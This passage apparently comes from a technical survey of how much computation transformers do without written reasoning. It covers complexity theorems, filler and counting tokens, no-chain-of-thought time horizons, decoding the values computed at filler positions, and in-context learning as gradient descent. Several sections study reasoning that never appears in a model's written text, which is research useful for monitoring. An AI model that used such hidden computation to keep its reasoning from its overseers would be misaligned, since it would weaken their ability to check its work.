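It's unclear which column of the table describes real models. They use a fixed number of bits, which suggests the weaker classes. Li and colleagues cite Llama 2, a 2023 language model that accepts 4,096 tokens and uses bfloat16. This format has no number between 256 and 258, so the model can't spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens. But on short inputs, 16 bits can easily exceed log n. Li and colleagues use this to explain why their 16-bit models learned modular addition, even though no transformer with a fixed number of bits can do it at every input length.

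### Steps that the model doesn't write down

A model can also take more sequential steps without writing words, by feeding its vectors back into the network. Looped transformers do this at every position. Coconut (chain of continuous thought) uses the final vector in place of the next token's embedding. Xu and Sato (2026) compared both designs with written chains in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They showed that evaluating a circuit can take a number of written tokens that grows with its number of gates, or a number of iterations that grows with its depth, because one vector can hold the values of many gates. The small circuit above would take five written tokens or three iterations. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 100 would take about a million tokens or 100 iterations.

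The saving requires a much larger model, since the embedding dimension in this construction grows with the number of gates. With an embedding that large and values of about log n bits, about (log n)ᵏ iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of written tokens, a model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. To prove this, Xu and Sato divide the chain into blocks of about log n tokens and use a result of Li and colleagues to replace each block with a constant-depth circuit.

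Written chains have a different advantage when the model chooses its tokens at random. Xu and Sato show that repeated sampling lets the model estimate how many solutions certain problems have, even where an exact count is intractable for a deterministic model that reasons in vectors. A model with a written chain can also approximately sample from some probability distributions that the deterministic model can't.

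The two methods can be combined. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a transformer that repeats a block of layers L times before it writes each token. It needs 1/L as many written tokens and 1/L as much context as the same simulation without loops. With ten loops, a chain of 1,000 tokens would shrink to 100. The amount of text a model writes may therefore be a poor measure of how many sequential steps it has taken. The proof assumes that the model's memory already contains the input in a suitable form, and Zhou and Lu report no experiments. They suspect that such models would be hard to train, because ordinary training on text would give no direct feedback on the steps between the written tokens.

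## Frontier models made to answer at once

The theorems so far concern transformers built or trained for one task. To test how much a large language model can do without a chain of thought, researchers give it ordinary questions and let it write only the answer. They tell it to reply immediately, restrict its output format, or write the start of its reply themselves, for example "Answer:", so that the next token has to belong to the answer. A long answer still takes several forward passes, but the model can't use them to write out intermediate steps.

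### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and questions relevant to AI safety. They measured difficulty by the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with these times, and the researchers ran small trials to get them for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real human times.

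For each model, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success p on a question that takes a person t minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The fit determines the 50 per cent time horizon h, which is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and b, which sets how quickly that chance falls as t increases. With h = 3 and b = 1, for example, a model would answer 75 per cent of one-minute questions correctly and 23 per cent of ten-minute questions.

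GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). At that rate, GPT-2's horizon would have been one or two seconds, which is too short to time people reliably on most questions.

Ward and colleagues also used a measure of difficulty independent of human times. They had o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and measured the question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that led to a right answer. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can immediately answer questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571. The interval is narrower partly because the calculation ignores uncertainty in the token counts. The researchers also had to drop every question that o3-mini never solved.

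The study extends work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who tested models on mathematics problems without a chain of thought. Ward and colleagues found doubling times of 246 to 387 days for single subject areas, so a trend for mathematics alone may differ from the overall one. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. The trends with and without written reasoning diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

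Three minutes of human work doesn't correspond to any fixed number of sequential steps. Adding up a column of 50 numbers takes a person with a calculator a few minutes, but a circuit of majority gates can do it in a fixed number of levels. Some of the questions also test factual recall, so a model may have memorized answers that a person has to work out. On the other hand, reasoning models don't usually answer immediately, and forcing them to may lower their scores, so the researchers regard their horizon as a lower bound. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The researchers claim only that this much reasoning could take place without appearing in the text, not that current models hide their reasoning.

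### Counting before the answer

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute with but don't record intermediate results. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. Greenblatt found that newer models do benefit, without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that he tested Gemini 3 Pro on questions that chain three facts, and that 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised its accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent.

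*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task. The tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between every question and its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

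| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
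| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error between one and two points, so the gains for the two Claude models are clear, while GPT-5.2 shows no consistent benefit. GPT-5.5 does almost as well without the filler, but its scores are less certain than most because its provider doesn't let users write the start of a reply. Models sometimes reason in words despite the instructions, especially on hard problems, and the researchers discard those replies, which can leave an easier set of problems. Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score, for example, rose by 30 points with filler, but the model had written out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of its replies. Neither this study nor the one by Ward and colleagues includes a model newer than GPT-5.5.

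### Repeating the prompt

Repeating the question adds positions too, but it also changes what the model can read at each position. In February and March 2025, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested seven models with the whole prompt given twice (*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, 2025). When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. With reasoning allowed, it helped in 5 of 28 combinations and hurt in one. The researchers note that reasoning models often learn to restate the question anyway.

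A simple explanation is the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. When the prompt is repeated, every token of the second copy can attend to the entire first copy. In line with this, repetition helped more on multiple-choice tests when the options came before the question. The largest gain was on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, where the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21 to 97 per cent. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help.

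Repetition should also help with chains of lookups. Even if a prompt lists the teachers before the mothers, the second list of teachers comes after the first list of mothers, so the model can look up Carol's mother before it reaches the final question.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question made no difference on three question-answering datasets. That may be because the model doesn't get a second copy of the passage to read after seeing the question.

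### A cue to be careful, or extra computation

A string of filler might help only because it signals that the question is hard and deserves care. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that filler can act as a cue. Some of their tests on Claude Opus 4.5 count against this as the whole explanation. In one set, they used the word "pause" as filler on the multiplication task:

| Prompt | Correct answers (per cent) |
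|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8 |
| Filler after the question | 80.7 |
| The same, with no mention of filler in the instructions | 80.8 |
| Filler before the question | 73.4 |

A cue should work whether it comes before or after the question. But if the model uses the filler to work on the problem, the filler's position matters, because under the causal mask only filler after the question can attend to it.

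Filler can help even without any such work. On multiplication without solved examples, counting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. The filler positions then had no information about the problem, so the model can't have been working on it there. Filler can also lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B, running on the researchers' own hardware, solved 90.6 per cent of the multiplications without filler but almost none after a list of animals, because it stopped using the short answer format and wrote very long replies.

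Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose a mechanism that involves neither a cue nor extra work on the question. They put long rows of slashes before mathematics questions and tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On a set of 500 problems, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points. Each slash takes a little of the attention, so the first layer's output for a meaningful token changes from a to

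λa + b

where λ is slightly less than 1 and b is a nearly constant shift that comes from the slashes. This leaves fewer values close to zero inside the first feed-forward network. When the researchers pushed such values away from zero directly, without adding any tokens, they obtained similar gains. Their account can't explain most of the benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, which gained little from filler before the question. Filler therefore seems to have more than one effect, and a higher score alone doesn't show which one produced it.

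### Decoding what happens at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for the computation itself in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose questions whose intermediate values have names. One type asks for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). Another gives equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79, so the model must go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164. Adding dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21 to 24 per cent on the sums and from 31 to 61 per cent on the equations.

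With dots in the prompt, the position that produces the answer attended less to the question and more to the dots, which in turn attended to the question. The researchers then used the logit lens, which takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities. For sums of two facts, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second number further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

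A value that researchers can read from a vector may play no part in the answer. To test this, they took the keys and values stored at the dots for one question and inserted them while the model was answering another. The questions asked for the sum of a recalled fact and a given number, and each pair differed only in the fact. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose on average from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token. In 13 per cent of cases, the model gave that answer. The dots influence the answer, but the model can still attend to the second question and often answers it.

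Finally, the researchers tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 tokens that stood out most at the dots in each example and asked another language model to guess what the first model had been computing. Its top two guesses contained the right values in 82 to 94 per cent of the examples, depending on the task and model. Part of this success comes from other tokens in the list, such as fragments of the names of chemical elements. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, the second model still named both correct numbers in 39 per cent of DeepSeek V3's examples and 28 per cent of Kimi K2's. The recovery rates cover only questions that the first model answered correctly.

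For the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers with or without dots. This fits the theory that filler lets a model do more work in parallel but adds no sequential steps. Four operations in a row can fit into the roughly 60 layers of these models, and the dots may make the calculation more reliable by spreading it over more positions. Longer chains, or goals that can't be expressed in a single token, could be much harder to decode.

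### Combining two facts from memory

A question such as "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?" differs from the lookups in the earlier theorems because the facts are stored in the model's weights rather than given in the prompt. The model can use a fact stored in a particular layer only if it needs the fact at that layer. Eden Biran and colleagues, cited by Brauer and colleagues, found that language models identify the intermediate entity (here Chandigarh) in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers. In those cases the model probably had the second fact, but only in layers the calculation had already passed.

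In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this problem by training an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts (the "practised" ones) also appeared in two-fact questions. After long training, the model answered new two-fact questions perfectly when both facts were practised, and its accuracy also improved when only the second was. Accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact was unpractised, even though the model had learned both facts.

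By the fifth layer, the model has found the intermediate entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. But when a training example requires only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up facts that appear only in such examples. Training them to retrieve these facts from vectors greatly improved the results, which confirmed this explanation. A looped transformer, which ran the same four layers twice, answered all types of question because its second pass could use the facts stored for the first.

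Looping doesn't always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on facts about two separate groups of 500 entities but included two-fact questions about only one group. An eight-layer transformer and a looped one correctly answered at most 1.2 per cent of two-fact questions about the other group, and less than 32 per cent of new ones about the first. Zhang and Chen suggest that the looped model failed because its second round received the intermediate entity only inside a hidden vector, not as the token embedding that represents it in single-fact sentences. They add that a looped model can succeed when training includes many more two-fact examples per fact.

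Their own design, Baton, turns the result of the first round into a token embedding before the second round begins, much as a model does when it writes a token in a chain of thought. At their best, two of the three versions correctly answered at least 98 per cent of the questions about the other group, as long as training rewarded only the final answer.

Ordinary language models learn to predict every token, and this made the task harder. After "the mother of Ann's", the next word might be "birthplace" or "employer", so training rewards the model for guessing a relation when it should be identifying the mother. Trained this way, one of the two successful versions failed completely. The other reached an average of 78 per cent and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts. Zhang and Chen could remove some of the causes but not the decline. The result suggests that a model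 can know two facts without being able to combine them at once. It doesn't show that language models in general can't combine facts, because the models tested were tiny and the sentences artificial.

### Why the theorems still hold

None of these successes contradicts the theorems, which concern inputs that grow without limit. The expressions in the arithmetic test have at most seven operations. Computing a fixed number of additions and multiplications is in TC0, so no conjecture about complexity classes rules out answering at once. The bound on composing functions in a decoder with several layers is even further from applying in practice. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that it would apply to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model with 28 layers, only for prompts so long that the number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits.

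The bound also limits only how much information attention can move from tables in the prompt. A model doesn't have to move facts stored in its weights this way, so success on two-fact or three-fact questions does little to test the theorem.

A failure without a chain of thought doesn't confirm the theorems either. Kurtulush found that written reasoning raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 23 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but made no difference on ARC-Challenge, a science test where the model already scored 90.5 per cent. He labels GSM8K P-complete and ARC-Challenge TC0. But GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, so the P-complete label describes a version of the task with no limit on the number of steps. The contrast does fit the idea that written steps help when each calculation depends on the last.

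Writing out intermediate steps can also help with questions that need no chain of calculations. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) reports that reasoning improves the recall of simple facts, partly because the extra tokens allow more hidden computation and partly because generating related facts helps the model retrieve the right one. The gap in accuracy between answering at once and answering after reasoning therefore reflects recall as well as sequential computation.

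## One attention layer and one gradient step

To identify the algorithm behind in-context learning, researchers have studied one of the smallest models that can do it, a single layer of linear attention trained on regression. Such a layer and one step of gradient descent from zero both compute a sum of outputs weighted by dot products. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that make the layer's prediction equal to the prediction after one gradient step.

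### Building the step

Each example occupies one token, the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query is the token (x_query, 0), with a zero where the answer should go. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the output, so the score between an example and the query is xᵢ·x_query. The value matrix erases the input and reverses the sign of the output, which gives (0, −yᵢ). The last matrix multiplies everything by η/k, where η is the step size and k is the number of examples. The layer adds the result to the query token, whose last entry becomes

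−(η/k) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

Reversing the sign gives the prediction. It equals v·x_query for the estimate

v = (η/k) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and this is where one gradient step from zero leads if the error is averaged over the examples. (The introduction used the sum of the errors, so its step sizes are smaller by a factor of k.)

Take the introduction's examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), with the query 3 and a step size of 0.2:

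| Token | Score with the query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −4 | −24 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by 0.2/2 gives −3, so the prediction is 3. Gradient descent gives the same prediction. Its first step moves the weight from 0 to 0.2 × (2 + 8)/2 = 1, and 1 × 3 = 3. The true answer is 6, because the hidden weight is 2.

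The layer also updates the example tokens. It subtracts from each output what the new weight of 1 already explains, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (2, 4) becomes (2, 2). A second layer could take the next step from these remainders, even though the new weight appears nowhere in the network.

A step size of 0.4 would have reached the true weight in one step. But the step size is part of the trained weights, so the layer uses the same one for every prompt. For two examples that both have the input 1, the ideal step size would be 1. Least squares avoids this problem by computing the right scale from the inputs in the prompt.

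### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer from small random weights to see whether it would learn their construction. Each prompt contained ten examples with ten input numbers each. The inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, the hidden weights came from a normal distribution, and the outputs had no noise. The researchers compared the trained layer with one that had the constructed weights and a step size tuned on 10,000 prompts.

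On 10,000 test prompts, the two layers had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. The researchers also measured how sensitive each prediction was to changes in the query. Because both predictions are linear in the query, these sensitivities are the layers' estimates of the hidden weights. The two layers' estimates also agreed almost perfectly.

Two different algorithms could still produce similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. Only two matrix products affect the output, one from the key and query matrices and one from the value and output matrices. Doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this scale, the trained products looked the same as the constructed ones. A third layer, made by averaging the trained and constructed weights, also had the same loss.

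The agreement extended to data unlike the training prompts. When the researchers enlarged the inputs or the hidden weights, both layers got worse in the same way. Applying either layer repeatedly made its error grow, but when they multiplied each update by 0.75, both layers reduced the error at the same rate for 50 rounds.

These tests show convincingly what the layer computes, but "gradient descent" is only one description of it. With a step size of 1, the same computation is the averaging baseline of Garg and colleagues. It is also a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts by weighting known outputs by how similar their inputs are to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the smoothing view is limited because it comes from looking at only one layer. They call trained transformers mesa-optimisers, meaning learned models that themselves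 run an optimisation procedure. That seems a strong term for a single layer, which takes one step from a fixed starting point and repeats nothing. Testing whether the steps continue requires models with several layers.

### Why nothing else does better

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that no weights give a linear attention layer a lower average loss than those that implement one step of gradient descent. They assume that the inputs and the task's hidden weights come from an isotropic normal distribution, meaning one that varies equally in every direction. The outputs may contain noise.

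The proof starts from ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance, which is the best possible method for such data. The layer's prediction is linear in the query, so the layer in effect estimates the hidden weights. Its average loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between this estimate and the ridge estimate. The layer can't reduce that distance to zero, because ridge regression inverts a matrix, while the layer can only add up products of the numbers in each example. The proof therefore has to find which of the estimates the layer can produce is closest to the ridge estimate on average.

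The answer follows from two symmetries. First, reversing the signs of the hidden weights and the noise reverses every output, and the reversed prompt is just as likely as the original. The ridge estimate changes sign too. Any part of the layer's estimate that stays the same, such as a sum of squared outputs, is right as often as it is wrong and only adds error. This leaves a fixed matrix times the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Second, rotating all the inputs and hidden weights together leaves the distribution unchanged, so the best matrix must multiply every direction by the same number. That number is the step size, and the result is one step of gradient descent.

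The uniform inputs of von Oswald and colleagues don't have this rotational symmetry, but their distribution stays the same when one flips the sign of a coordinate or swaps two coordinates. That is enough for the second part of the argument, so the theorem's conclusion also fits the experiment.

The best step may still be a poor one. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, calculated that without noise the best step size for k examples and d unknowns is

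η = k / (k + d + 1)

On average, this leaves (d + 1)/(k + d + 1) of the squared error in the estimate. The next table applies the formula to the prompts of Garg and colleagues, which have 20 unknowns, and adds the results of their trained 12-layer transformer from the introduction. A model that always answered zero would get an error of 1.

| Examples | Averaging (step size 1) | Best single linear layer | Trained 12-layer transformer |
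|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

To get its error down to 0.01, the single layer would need 2,079 examples, while 20 are enough for least squares.

Mahankali and colleagues also proved that the best layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression when the outputs come from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. The proof is nearly the same, because it relies only on the distribution of functions having the same two symmetries. This weakens the idea that training produces gradient descent because it suits the task. The layer probably takes a linear step because its architecture can't make use of anything more complex.

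### Inputs that vary more in some directions

Real inputs rarely vary equally in every direction, and their covariance matrix Σ describes how much they vary in each. With many examples, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ approaches Σw instead of w, so a plain gradient step gives too much weight to high-variance directions and too little to low-variance ones. A layer can correct for this by preconditioning the step.

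Ahn and colleagues found the best preconditioning matrix for normally distributed inputs, isotropic hidden weights and outputs without noise. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, it multiplies the gradient by

1 / ( (k + 1)λ/k + T/k )

where T is the sum of the variances in all directions. When k is large this is close to 1/λ, which cancels the distortion. When k is small, the term T/k makes the steps more cautious, because chance variation in the inputs would otherwise swamp the estimate in directions with low variance.

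Suppose there are only two directions, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1. The formula then gives these values:

| Examples | Multiplier, variance 100 | Multiplier, variance 1 | Squared error left, variance 100 | Squared error left, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 9% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.2% | 9% |

A plain step with a multiplier of 0.01 would leave about 98 per cent of the squared error in the second direction, no matter how many examples the prompt contained.

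In their proof, Ahn and colleagues rotate the query so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, which lets them split the loss into one term for each coordinate. Each term depends on the product of two vectors of weights. They replace this product with an arbitrary matrix, which makes the term convex, so it has no false minima. They find each term's minimum by calculating averages of products of four normally distributed numbers. A single layer can reach all these minima at once, so allowing arbitrary matrices does not lower the best achievable loss.

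Mahankali and colleagues obtained a simpler preconditioner, Σ⁻¹ times a single step size, by assuming that the hidden weights are larger in directions where the inputs vary less. Each direction then contributes equally to the outputs on average, and rescaling the inputs reduces the problem to the isotropic case.

### Getting there by training

Training may not find the best weights, because the output depends on the product of two matrices, which makes the loss non-convex. If a pair of matrices is optimal, reversing the signs of both gives another optimal pair. Halfway between these pairs, both matrices are zero and the layer always predicts zero. Gradient descent can't leave that point, because each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so both gradients are zero.

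Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training nevertheless reaches a global minimum from a suitable random start. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and measured the loss over all possible prompts instead of a finite sample. Ahn and colleagues report that this minimum has the same structure as the preconditioned step they found.

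The starting point matters because gradient flow never increases the loss, so a layer that already predicts slightly better than zero can't return to the zero matrices. A layer that starts very close to them may stay near them for a long time. This may be why von Oswald and colleagues, who started with very small weights, saw sudden drops in the training loss that depended on the random start.

### When the inputs change

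The preconditioner is fixed during training, so it reflects the covariance of the training prompts, not the current prompt. Suppose a layer has learned from long prompts whose inputs have variance 1 in every direction, so its step size is close to 1. If all the inputs are then doubled, their variance becomes 4, and the layer's estimate approaches 4w instead of w as the number of examples grows. In general, a layer trained on covariance Σ and tested on covariance Σ′ approaches the estimate Σ⁻¹Σ′w. Least squares still finds w because it inverts the covariance matrix of the prompt's own inputs.

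Changing the hidden weights does less harm. Doubling them doubles the estimate, so without noise the relative error stays the same. Zhang and colleagues likewise found, more generally, that the trained layer tolerates several kinds of change but not a change in the input covariance.

Varying the covariance from prompt to prompt during training doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow still finds a global minimum, but the resulting layer fails under mild changes in the covariance because one fixed matrix can't be the inverse of many different covariance matrices. Large transformers with softmax did better in their experiments, which suggests that the weakness is specific to the single linear layer.

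### What the exact results leave out

These theorems describe a layer with one attention head, no softmax and no feed-forward network. In this layer, the key and query matrices are merged into one trainable matrix, and the value and output matrices into another. If the original matrices are large enough, merging them doesn't affect what the layer can compute, but it changes the path training takes. The formula for the preconditioner also relies on properties of normally distributed inputs.

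There is some reason to think the simplified model is still informative. Ahn and colleagues cite their later work, which found that common training methods behave in much the same way on shallow linear transformers learning regression as on practical transformers learning language. This is evidence about how training proceeds, but not about which algorithm a language model learns.

Another simplification is putting each example's input and output in the same token. In ordinary prompts they occupy separate tokens, and a layer must first bring them together. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with two attention layers on prompts with separate tokens. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each position became strongly dependent on the next token. The researchers conclude that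 the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second takes the gradient step. They could train this model only with softmax in the first layer, so softmax seems to be useful for copying, even though it gets in the way of exact formulas.

Adding a feed-forward network before the attention layer extends the construction to nonlinear problems. The network turns each input x into a vector of features m(x), and the attention layer takes a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points in each prompt. The trained transformer made nearly the same predictions, before and after the step, as a feed-forward network trained together with an explicit gradient step on its last layer.

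### Putting the softmax back

With softmax, the correspondence becomes approximate. For a small score s, exp(s) is close to 1 + s, so a softmax head returns roughly the plain average of the values plus a small term that depends on the scores. The gradient step needs only the second term. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single softmax head couldn't match the loss of one gradient step.

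A second head can remove most of the unwanted average. If its scores have the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its result, the averages cancel and the terms that depend on the scores add up. Two heads came much closer to gradient descent, and their trained weights showed this kind of cancellation, but they still had difficulty matching its loss. One remaining discrepancy is the average value times the average score, which appears in the result because softmax weights must add up to one. This product tends to be small when the inputs are centred on zero, as they were in these experiments, but it is not small in the worked example above. Layer normalisation also worsened both the loss and the match.

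Ahn and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU attention, another nonlinear layer, which sets scores of one sign to zero. For isotropic inputs, and with one restriction on the weights, the best weights have the same form as before but a different step size. However, the layer then adds up only about half of the examples, those whose dot product with the query has a particular sign. So even when the weights match the construction, the layer does not compute exactly a gradient step on the whole prompt.

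### An exact match for classification

For sorting examples into two classes, softmax turns out to be exactly the right function. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels y of +1 or −1, which depend on which side of a hidden plane each input lies. The task is to find the direction θ perpendicular to that plane. Writing zᵢ for yᵢxᵢ, the loss on the prompt is

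L(θ) = (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ)

An example adds little to this loss if θ puts it far on the correct side. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by a measure of its size, so that steps don't become tiny as the loss falls. Dividing by the loss itself gives a step in the direction

Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ)

This is softmax attention with scores −θ·zᵢ and values zᵢ. The exponentials, which prevented a match for regression, are now part of the gradient. If one example lies exactly on the boundary and another has θ·z = 2, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the step depends mostly on the example that θ has not yet classified. Each layer takes one such step, and as layers are added, the direction of θ approaches that of the plane with the widest gap between the classes.

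Zhang and Cao follow a convention that groups this loss with logistic regression, but the match would be only approximate for the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−θ·z)). Unlike the layers discussed earlier, theirs receives the products yᵢxᵢ, which a preceding layer would have to compute, and returns the vector θ instead of a prediction for a query.

They also proved that training a single layer leads to these weights, and that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each stage. However, the training target is the result of one ordinary gradient step, so the layer is trained to imitate gradient descent, although it learns the normalised version. In the regression theorems, the layer was trained only on the correct answers, so its gradient step was not built into the target. For regression with softmax, Zhang and Cao cite a 2024 convergence proof by Huang and colleagues, but note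 that it requires a strong assumption about how training proceeds.

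## Writing out each gradient step: the same layer with chain of thought

A single linear attention layer takes only one gradient step because its estimate of the hidden weights never returns to its input. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) let the layer output its estimate, take it back as input and improve it.

They also changed the task from predicting the output for a query, as in the previous section, to in-context weight prediction. The prompt contains n examples but no query, and the layer must output the hidden vector w, which has d numbers. The inputs and w are drawn from isotropic normal distributions, and the outputs have no noise.

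### What a single pass leaves over

Without written steps, the best layer still takes one gradient step from zero. Huang and colleagues proved this with a method similar to that of Mahankali and colleagues. The layer's estimate is

v = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with η = n/(n + d + 1)

which is the same step size as before. The remaining error follows from a short calculation. Let S be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, which describes how much the inputs in the prompt vary in each direction. Since yᵢ = xᵢ·w, the estimate equals ηSw. The loss is half the squared distance between the estimate and w. On average S is the identity matrix and S² is (n + d + 1)/n times the identity, so the average loss is

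½ d (1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n)

With the best η this becomes

d(d + 1) / (2(n + d + 1))

For 10 unknowns and 20 examples, the loss is 110/62, or about 1.77. A layer that always output zero would have a loss of 5. Increasing the number of unknowns and examples in proportion doesn't help, because with two examples per unknown about a third of the initial loss always remains.

### Reading the estimate back

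With a chain of thought, the prompt ends with a token that holds the current estimate. Each token has separate places for an input, an output, an estimate and a constant. An example is (xᵢ, yᵢ, 0, 0), and the starting estimate is (0, 0, w₀, 1) with w₀ = 0. Huang and colleagues chose the key and query matrices so that the score between example i and the latest estimate v is

xᵢ·v − yᵢ

This is the error that v makes on that example, and the constant 1 in the estimate's token is there so that the score can include −yᵢ. The value of each example is −ηxᵢ, in the place reserved for the estimate. The layer adds up the values weighted by the scores, divides by n and adds the result to v:

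v_new = v − (η/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ·v − yᵢ) xᵢ

This is exactly one gradient step. The layer appends the new estimate to the prompt as the next token and runs again. After k written estimates, it runs once more to give its answer, so it takes k + 1 steps. Earlier estimates have zeros in the entries the value matrix uses as an input, so they have no effect.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the introduction, with a step size of 0.2, give these steps:

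| Estimate read | Score of (1, 2) | Score of (2, 4) | Change | Estimate written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.25 | 1.75 |

Gradient descent gave the same numbers in the introduction. The layer's weights are the same in every row, and only the last token differs.

### How many steps are enough

Each step multiplies the error by the matrix I − ηS. Along a direction in which the inputs in the prompt have variance λ, the error therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. If the prompt has far more examples than unknowns, S is close to the identity and λ is close to 1 in every direction. The loss after t steps is then about

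(d/2)(1 − η)²ᵗ

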